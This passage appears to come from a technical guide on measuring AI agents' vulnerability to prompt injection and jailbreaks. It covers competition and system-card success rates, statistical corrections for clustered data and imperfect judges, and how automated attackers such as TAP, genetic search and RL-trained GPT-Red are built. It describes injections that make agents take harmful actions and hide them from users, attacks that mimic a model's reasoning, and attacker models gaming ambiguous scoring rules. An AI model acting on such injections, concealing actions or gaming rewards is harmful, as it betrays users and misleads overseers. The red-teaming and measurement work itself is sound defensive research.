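*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that shows how much these choices matter. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with support from AI companies and government institutes, and 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. In each scenario, the agent was doing an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the attacker controlled one piece of content that it read. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply.

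Participants made 271,588 attempts, and chose which ones to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response to each. They submitted 67,634, and the judges accepted 8,648 as successful. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is the better choice because participants had already seen the results when they decided what to submit. The 3.2% rate may be slightly too low, since an attack that worked but that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

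The gap between models also depends on the measure.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success of 2,679 collected attacks when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The results exclude four of the 41 scenarios, which came from a pilot. A company that read only that 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded might not expect that attackers had succeeded at least once in more than a third of the scenarios.

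The scenario count depends on how many attempts people made, so a share of scenarios means little without that number. Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 320 attempts per scenario and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 530. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate until the end, so a longer competition might have raised the count of 13.

The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply also met this requirement in only about half of those. If the outsider has received the money, the travel company has lost it even if the assistant then mentions the payment to the customer, so the 16% figure is more useful to the company.

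The configuration favoured attackers in some ways. The organisers asked companies to switch off their filters, and they disabled extended reasoning on most models, though not on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas the outsider attacking the refund assistant sees only whether the money arrives. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-shot attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as rates for real deployments.

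The bottom row of the table shows how the choice of attacks affects the success rate. The organisers collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them again on all the models. In this rerun, attacks succeeded less often on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, than on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Most of the collected attacks had first worked on weaker models, because more attacks had succeeded against them, and such attacks rarely worked on strong models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models.

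A benchmark made only from the Qwen attacks would therefore have given Opus 4.5 a success rate of zero, while one made from the 44 attacks that had broken that model would have given at least 50%. The second rate would have been below 100% because an attack that worked once often failed when the organisers repeated it.

### Success within k attempts

If an attack has chance *p* of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same arithmetic used for replaying an attack after a fix. Putting a published single-attempt rate into this formula may misstate the risk from a persistent attacker, because real tries may not be independent or equally likely to succeed.

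Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark uses attacks from an earlier competition, chosen because they worked on several models. In its news report *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder gives the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Anthropic's system card has one chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not specify which chart it used.

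| Attempts | Published rate | Formula, with 4.7% in every scenario | Formula, with 63% of scenarios at 7.5% and the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

When the formula uses the same probability for every scenario, its result is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Easy scenarios usually produce a success early, after which further attempts add nothing, and most attempts on hard scenarios fail. The last column shows that even a crude division into breakable and unbreakable scenarios fits the published figures closely.

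Three figures are not enough to prove that this division is right. The other 37% of scenarios could be breakable but so hard that a hundred attempts rarely succeed, or they could need a different kind of attack from those in the benchmark. Distinguishing these possibilities would require more attempts or different attacks.

When success rates differ between scenarios, putting the average rate into the formula overstates success within *k* attempts, as long as the attempts within each scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than the formula predicts, but Anthropic's tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks, also produced rates far below the prediction. Against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, without extended reasoning, Shade succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% with 200, compared with the formula's prediction of about 75%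 for 200 attempts.

The company should therefore apply the formula to each scenario separately and average the results afterwards. Its threat model gives each attacker ten tries.

| Scenario | Successes in 25 attempts | Estimated rate per attempt | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48% | Over 99% |
| B | 8 | 32% | 98% |
| C | 5 | 20% | 89% |
| D | 3 | 12% | 72% |
| E | 1 | 4% | 34% |
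| F | 1 | 4% | 34% |
| Other 34 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 40 | | 3% | 11% |

Putting the overall 3% into the formula would have given 26% instead of 11%. The 11% may still be too low, because the calculation uses a success rate of zero for the 34 scenarios where no attack succeeded. A scenario with a true success rate of 5% would produce 25 failures in a row about 28% of the time.

The average also applies only to an attacker who picks a scenario at random. Somebody who knew about scenario A would almost certainly succeed within ten tries, so the company should give its developers the rate for each scenario along with the average.

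### Rates in system cards

AI companies publish success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections and measure how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

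| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If that rate held in every scenario, the formula would give a 38% success rate within 15 attempts, almost twice the published 20.0%, so scenarios probably differ in difficulty here too.

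The card also compares Sol's 3.1% for one attempt with Opus 5's 2.0% for fifteen. Such a mismatch would normally make the comparison misleading, as it does with 392 tries against one, but here the model with the lower rate faced more attempts. An attacker can't do worse with fifteen tries than with the first of them alone, so Opus 5's single-attempt rate must be 2.0% or lower. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that Opus 5 was harder to attack on this benchmark, though it doesn't show how much harder when both models face the same number of attempts.

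The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is much better evidence of progress than the fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 eight months earlier, because the 5.5% and 2.0% come from the same test with the same number of attempts. The 63% was measured on the older benchmark, with a hundred attempts allowed. According to the news site VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 still reported results on that benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A month later, Anthropic wrote in the card for Sonnet 5 that it had tested injections partly with a new benchmark.

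The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to compare over time. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4.5 resisted all of Shade's attacks, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives success rates of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 in what appears to be the same kind of test. In coding tasks, the rate for Opus 4.6 was zero. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the new model was less resistant to attacks in screen-based tasks or the attacks were stronger.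 Anthropic had announced that it would develop stronger attacks because Opus 4.5 had made the old ones useless for measuring further progress.

These tests also seem to be small. Every nonzero rate the two cards report for 200 attempts on screens is a multiple of 1/14 (78.6%, for example, is 11 out of 14). If there were 14 scenarios, each one would move the rate by about seven percentage points. This would explain why the older Sonnet 4.5's rate after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one scenario, when Anthropic switched its safeguards on. With a single attempt and no extended reasoning, the safeguards lowered the rate from 28.4% to 18.9%.

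Comparing different companies' reports is harder still. VentureBeat's survey of documents from spring 2026 found that OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors to other services. Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. A travel company choosing between these models could not rank them from those documents. It would have to run the same scenarios on each model, with the same number of attempts and its own prompts, tools and filters.

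## How far the measured rate can be from the true one

The 3% success rate from the first round of testing the refund assistant is an estimate, and it can be wrong for two reasons. The testers ran only a sample of the possible attacks, and another sample might have given a different rate. The judge may also have recorded some failed attacks as successes, or some successful ones as failures. Running more attempts reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

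### Sampling error

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For a rate *p* measured over *n* independent attempts, the usual formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval is 1.9% to 4.1%.

But the attempts were not independent. All 30 successes came from six of the 40 scenarios, and 12 came from scenario A alone. Once one attack works in scenario A, the next one there is much more likely to work, and statisticians call such data clustered. The company would learn almost nothing about the rest of the assistant from another thousand attacks in scenario A.

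To allow for this, the team can calculate a success rate for each scenario and treat the 40 rates as the data. The margin is then 1.96 × *s*/√40, where *s* is the standard deviation of the 40 rates.

| Treatment of the 30 successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attempts | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| 40 scenarios, if six of them had five successes each | 0.8% to 5.2% |
| 40 scenarios, with the actual 12, 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1 successes | Just above 0% to 6.0% |

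The interval widens as the successes become more concentrated. With the actual counts, the 1,000 attempts are worth only about 130 independent ones.

The first interval is about right if the company wants to know how the assistant would do against new attacks in the same 40 scenarios. Usually, though, the 40 scenarios stand for a larger set of situations that attackers could create, because attackers aren't limited to the company's list. In that case the company needs the scenario-based interval. This interval assumes that the 40 are a fair sample of the larger set, which is doubtful if the testers picked the scenarios they found most worrying.

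Clustering also affects how the company should use its next thousand attempts. Unlimited attempts in the same 40 scenarios would shrink the margin only from about 3.0 percentage points to 2.8. Spreading 1,000 attempts over 80 scenarios would shrink it to about 2.2, if the new scenarios varied as much as the old ones.

Scenarios can form clusters too. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how often AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests and runs each one ten times. The 600 are variants of 60 original requests, so the benchmark reports a second interval adjusted for the similarity between variants. If the travel company's 40 scenarios included ten versions of the same story about a lost card, the company would have to group those ten before calculating anything.

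Even the right formula can fail when there is little data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When they simulated clustered questions, the interval from the clustered formula also contained the true rate too rarely in small tests. They recommend Bayesian methods or, for independent questions, the Wilson interval, which is the range of true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. As a rough correction for round one, the company could use Wilson's formula with the equivalent of 130 independent attempts, which gives about 1% to 8%. This is more believable than an interval that nearly reaches zero after 30 successful attacks.

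### When no attack succeeds

Suppose none of the 1,000 attacks had worked. The usual formula would give a success rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the company had proved the assistant invulnerable. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show that the formula fails.

By the rule of three, if *n* independent attempts produce no successes, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 attempts, the upper bound is about 0.3%. This is the reverse of the calculation for clean replays after a fix.

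The bound is about 7% when counted by scenarios. If 7% of all possible scenarios were weak, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Running 25 attacks in each scenario doesn't lower this bound, because attacks on one scenario can't reveal a weakness in another that the testers never wrote. The rate per attempt would reach 7% only if attacks in the weak scenarios always worked, so the bound is conservative. The company would need about 300 scenarios without a successful attack to lower it to 1%.

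Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the same rule, the model could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

In round one, a program checked the payment records, so judging errors were probably rare. Suppose the company separately wants to know how often customers get the assistant to reveal its refund rules. A language model reads 1,000 transcripts and labels 30 as successes.

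The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these determine the rate that a test will report on average:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 2% and the true rate is 1.1%. The expected measured rate is then 0.90 × 1.1% + 0.02 × 98.9%, or about 3%.

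| | Judge records a success | Judge records a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack worked | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Attack failed | 20 | 969 | 989 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

About 20 of the 30 apparent successes are false. The judge labels about 98% of the transcripts correctly, yet it reports a success rate nearly three times the true one, because there are 989 failed attacks it could mistake for successes and only 11 successes it could miss. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a judge that recorded every attack as a failure would be right 98.9% of the time.

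Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the formula around:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (3% − 2%) / 88%, or 1.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. If the measured rate is below the FPR, the formula gives a negative number, which the team should report as zero.

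If a fix stopped every attack, the measured rate would fall only from 3% to 2%, because the false positives would remain. The developers might then think they had solved only a third of the problem.

At high success rates, the measured rate tends to be too low instead, because there are more real successes to miss. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the crossover point, which for this judge is a true rate of about 17%. On average, the measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it. A comparison between a weak system and a strong one therefore tends to understate the gap.

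False positives inflate the rate of success within *k* attempts even more, because one is enough to make a scenario count as broken. If the judge's errors are independent, an assistant that never fails would appear to fail within ten attempts in 18% of scenarios (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After 25 attempts per scenario, about 16 of the 40 scenarios would appear broken.

### The same judge on two systems

When a team compares two systems, the judge's errors cancel out only if the judge makes the same errors on both.

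Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the average measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge misses 24% of real successes against the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures as successes, which makes the measured rate too low. For the second system, they imply error rates of 10% and 30%, which make the measured rate too high.

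This can happen to the travel company when it changes only the assistant's tone. Suppose a new version explains at length why it cannot discuss the refund rules, and the judge mistakes these explanations for the rules themselves, which raises its FPR from 2% to 4%. The measured rate would rise from 3% to 4.9% while the true rate stayed at 1.1%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found real cases in the literature. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, had an unusual way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harm, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' errors also depend on the type of attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, and these may draw confused answers that a judge wrongly counts as harmful, which makes the attack seem stronger than it is.

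### Programs, models and people as judges

Even a program that checks payment records can make mistakes. If the test system posts refunds overnight and the program checks in the evening, it will miss every successful attack.

Programs do much worse when they have to interpret language. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores the replies. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own checks, which mostly look for particular words or patterns, and a language model, Grok-4.1, each scored every reply, so any difference between the two sets of scores came from the evaluator.

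In 22 of the 25 categories, the two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, including one where they disagreed on 97%. For those six, the choice of evaluator largely determined the success rate.

To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 disputed categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's checks 72%. In the category for malicious code, the figures were 95% and 21%. But Garak's checks agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok-4.1 did in four categories, including one where they look for memorised text in the reply.

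"Right" here means agreement with GPT-5.2, which itself matched the human verdict on 93% of 200 replies that one of the researchers labelled by hand. Ten of its 14 errors were false positives. Erez and colleagues also give Garak's success rates error bars of up to 33 percentage points, but they assume that all of an evaluator's errors go in the same direction, so the error bars are closer to a worst case.

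The study shows that a team can use different kinds of judge for different categories. Replacing Garak's checks in the few categories where they did worst raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and cost 15 cents per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 checks replaced, and replacing the rest lowered it slightly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers less encouraging evidence on model judges. It compared four specialised safety classifiers with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the classifiers' results were close to chance.

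For that finding, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The same classifiers would look much better on a normal run. But the flagged answers make up the success rate, so poor accuracy on them matters a great deal. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

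An earlier result, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), looked much better. On a set of 100 answers, about half of them successful jailbreaks, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time. That may be good enough to compare attacks that work half the time. But if the true success rate is 1% and the judge wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 6%.

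All these studies use human judgment as the reference, but people disagree too, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022 when they reread attacks by crowdworkers. Human labellers therefore need a written criterion. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. Labellers who counted only usable answers would have recorded fewer successful attacks. For the refund assistant, the criterion has to specify whether a vague paraphrase of one rule counts as revealing the rules.

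### Three judges, then five

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and used a panel of judges to confirm successful attacks. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max then re-examined each one, and a success counted if at least two of them considered the answer harmful. The panel confirmed 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. The strongest attack worked on 11.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5.

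Franco's revised version reports a flaw in this panel. One of the three judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it judged, so an attack needed only one more vote to be confirmed. Franco replaced the panel with five judges from five companies and required four votes. The confirmed successes fell to 1,315 and 620, and the strongest attack's rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%, although the attacks and the answers had not changed.

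The revision also added a newer model, Fable 5.1, and showed how the results depend on the number of votes required. The rates below cover the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, with 15,652 attempts against each model.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
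| 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule, but the order of the other two models depends on the rule. The rate for Opus 4.8 ranges from 1.4% to 10.4% for the same set of answers, far more than sampling error would produce with this many attempts. Most of the drop in the last row comes from one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%.

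The study also shows that a single judge's errors can vary widely by attack method. Against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54% of the successes that the scoring model had flagged for TAP, but only 16% of those it had flagged for PAIR. Comparing the two methods by raw flags would have greatly overrated PAIR relative to TAP.

Requiring more votes removes false positives but also rejects some real successes. The panel received only the answers that the scoring model had flagged, so it could not recover any successes that model had missed. Franco therefore calls the rates lower bounds, but this holds only if the panel's false confirmations don't outnumber the missed successes. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale. Agreement between judges isn't enough to show that their verdicts are correct, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which its judges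 were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

### Correcting the rate

The travel company can correct its 3% figure by having people label some of the transcripts. The labelers should apply the written criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should also read each transcript to the end, because some answers begin like a refusal and then supply the harmful content. Franco found this in about a fifth of a random sample of unanimously confirmed answers.

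When successes are rare, people can read every transcript that the judge flagged. In the example, they would read 30 and confirm 10. They would also read a random sample of the other 970 to look for missed successes. If they read 200 and found none, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed no more than 12. After reading 230 transcripts in total, they would put the true number of successes among these 1,000 attempts between 10 and 22, or 1.0% to 2.2%. This range does not include the sampling error.

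When an automated attacker produces far more flagged transcripts than people can read, the company needs to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a labelled sample and use the correction formula. The sample must include failed attacks that the judge correctly left unflagged, because the FPR can't be calculated without them. Labelling only flagged transcripts gives the share of flags that are correct, which changes with the true rate. For the judge in the example, that share is about a third when the true rate is 1.1% but 85% when it is 11%, so the company can't reuse the share from one round in the next.

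Lee and colleagues show how to divide the labelling between real successes and real failures. For this judge and a measured rate of 3%, the company should label about 14 failures for every success, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

Each system and each type of attack needs its own labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can go wrong without one, using two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same judge error rates, the apparent gap grew to 33 points in the wrong direction, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference.

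The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies every other error. Correcting the two models separately removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. With a judge that poor, the company should rely on people's verdicts alone.

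Human verdicts alone can be the better choice even when the model is a fairly good judge. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, if the company can afford only 250 human labels and the true rate is near 1%, it would get a more precise estimate by having people judge 250 random attempts than by using the labels to correct the model's verdicts. The model is still useful for finding transcripts that people should read.

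The final interval has to account for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose people label 200 failed attacks and 50 successful ones, and find that the judge wrongly flagged four of the failed attacks (2%) and recognised 45 of the successful ones (90%). The corrected rate is again 1.1%. If the company treated those two percentages as exact, its interval would be 0% to 2.3%. Lee and colleagues' formula, which allows for the small number of labels, gives 0% to 3.5%.

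That formula treats the attempts as independent, so the company also has to allow for clustering. It can do both by resampling. A program draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and redraws the human labels in the same way. It then recalculates the corrected rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Fiedler uses a similar method, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. With only 40 scenarios, the company should assume the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

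## How automated attackers work

In the first round on the refund assistant, the testers wrote every attack in advance, and a failed attack had no effect on the next one. An automated attacker is software, usually a language model, that writes attacks, tries them and revises them based on the results. It can make thousands of attempts while the testers do something else, but many of its successes may be versions of the same attack.

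### The basic loop

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, reduce the work of an automated attacker to four steps: propose, evaluate, score and refine. For the refund assistant, the loop could run like this:

1. The tester sets a goal, such as a refund on a stranger's booking paid to the outsider's card.
2. The attacker model writes a candidate email.
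3. Software delivers the email to the test inbox, has a simulated customer ask an ordinary question, and records the assistant's replies and tool calls.
4. A judge scores the result.
5. The attacker model reads the score and the record, then writes a new version.

The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

The payment records show only whether an attack succeeded. Most early attempts fail, and the attacker model learns little from a long list of failures. Many systems therefore add a judge, a language model that estimates how close each failed attack came to succeeding. An email that got the assistant to look up the stranger's booking would score higher than one the assistant ignored. This estimate should only guide the search, because otherwise an attack could count as a success just by fooling the judge. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored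 the failures, but only the benchmark's own program determined whether an attack had succeeded.

Feedback can also explain why an attack failed. In *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the judge picks the type of failure from a fixed list, such as the agent treating the injected text as ordinary data, and adds a sentence of explanation. The attacker model also receives the document its text will be inserted into, so it can match the style.

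An attacker with this much feedback knows more than the outsider in the company's threat model. This is fine for finding weaknesses, but the measured success rate applies to the better-informed attacker, not the outsider.

### Four families of method

The simplest automated attackers replay known attacks and vary them, for example by translating a request, encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play. The tool that Dheekonda and colleagues built has more than 450 such transformations. Some apply fixed rules, and others use a language model to rewrite the text. Replay needs no feedback and only one query per variant, but the attacks become less effective over time. In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, a fixed attack supplied with the AgentDojo benchmark worked in 10.4% of scenarios against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B and in 4.1% of a smaller sample against Claude Haiku 5.5.

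Repeated sampling makes many independent attempts at the same goal and keeps the ones that succeed. It needs only a signal of success, but later attempts don't use the results of earlier ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by giving the same attacker model the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or in a sequence where it could read each response before writing the next attack. The attacker succeeded on more test cases when it worked in sequence, especially when it had many queries.

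Search methods use earlier results to decide what to try next. PAIR keeps revising an attack in response to the target's answers. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several branches. He and colleagues' version began with three candidates and wrote three revisions of each one it kept. It discarded revisions that had drifted from the goal before sending them to the target, and developed only the highest-scoring of the rest. It could make up to 250 attempts per task. A genetic search maintains a varied population of attacks and writes new ones by altering one member, using others as inspiration. He and colleagues ran theirs for 31 generations of eight candidates, or 248 attempts.

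The choice of algorithm can greatly affect the attack success rate. With the same attacker model and almost the same budget, TAP hijacked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in 20 of 40 tasks, while the genetic search hijacked it in 37. A report that mentions only "an adaptive attacker with 250 attempts" therefore omits an important detail, the algorithm used.

These searches need the target's replies and tool calls, but not its internal weights. GCG, which adjusts a string of characters step by step, uses the weights to calculate which characters to change, so a travel company that rents its model without access to its weights could not run it. Methods like GCG also don't transfer directly to agents, because the calculation cannot pass through a tool call.

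The fourth family trains the attacker model by reinforcement learning. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and each attack earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attack in a group of eight works, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, the attacker has no difference to learn from, so training stalls against a target it never breaks. One attacker that Damianakis and Psounis tested, Climbing the Hill, trains on progressively tougher targets.

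| Family | What the attacker has to observe | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and mutation | Nothing during the attack | One per variant |
| Repeated sampling | Whether each attempt worked | As many as the tester can afford |
| Search | Replies and tool calls | About 250 to 600 per scenario in these studies |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether each training attack worked | Tens of thousands in training, then as few as one per scenario |

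In He and colleagues' study, two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, made about 32,000 and 16,000 attempts during training. This training makes their later attacks more effective. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B with its first attempt, about four times as many as the fixed attack.

Attempts also differ in how much computation they use, since some attackers write thousands of words of reasoning before each attempt. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compared attackers using equal amounts of computation, including training. Climbing the Hill reached an attack success rate of 84.1% with 41 attempts per scenario. Damianakis and Psounis's own attacker, AutoPI, which needs no training, reached 68.2% with up to 601 attempts.

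### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further with reinforcement learning, using roughly as much computing power as it uses on that stage for a production model. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, though its training also included jailbreaks.

Like the attacker that OpenAI built for its Atlas browser, GPT-Red can test a draft attack before submitting it. It writes the draft to a file and calls a query tool, which inserts the text into the scenario and runs the target model (the defender). The tool returns the defender's actions, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates many variants. In one example, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly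 narrowing the range of possible numbers.

The attacker, GPT-Red, and the defenders train at the same time. For each exercise, the training software chooses a scenario, a defender and a goal, such as getting an agent to send private data to an outside server. It also sets where GPT-Red may insert text, for example in one search result or the body of one email. GPT-Red tests its drafts and submits a final attack, and the software runs the defender on that attack alone. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

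In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist one type of attack, then rose when the attacker found another. Early attacks told the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the model's private reasoning, and the model acted on the planted text as if it were its own reasoning. Defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker had the query tool.

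A system rewarded for successful attacks may succeed in ways that don't reveal a real weakness. GPT-Red might edit something that no real attacker could reach, or replace a document so completely that the user's task is impossible. Programs and language models therefore check each attack against the scenario's limits, and invalid attacks receive zero reward. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation.

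Some empty successes are harder to exclude. In one scenario, the instructions banned emojis and other symbols, and an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program would have counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguities.

Another problem was that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some that resisted different types of attack, so that no single approach would work on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, the team took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

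### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

The meaning of the 13% is less clear. Dziemian and colleagues found success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in the competition, depending on the model, so 13% cannot be one of those rates. Wallace and colleagues describe removing the human-written attack from each scenario and having an AI model write a new one. The 13% may therefore be the share of stored human attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. If so, people may have written some of them against other models, whereas GPT-Red could tailor every attack to GPT-5.1.

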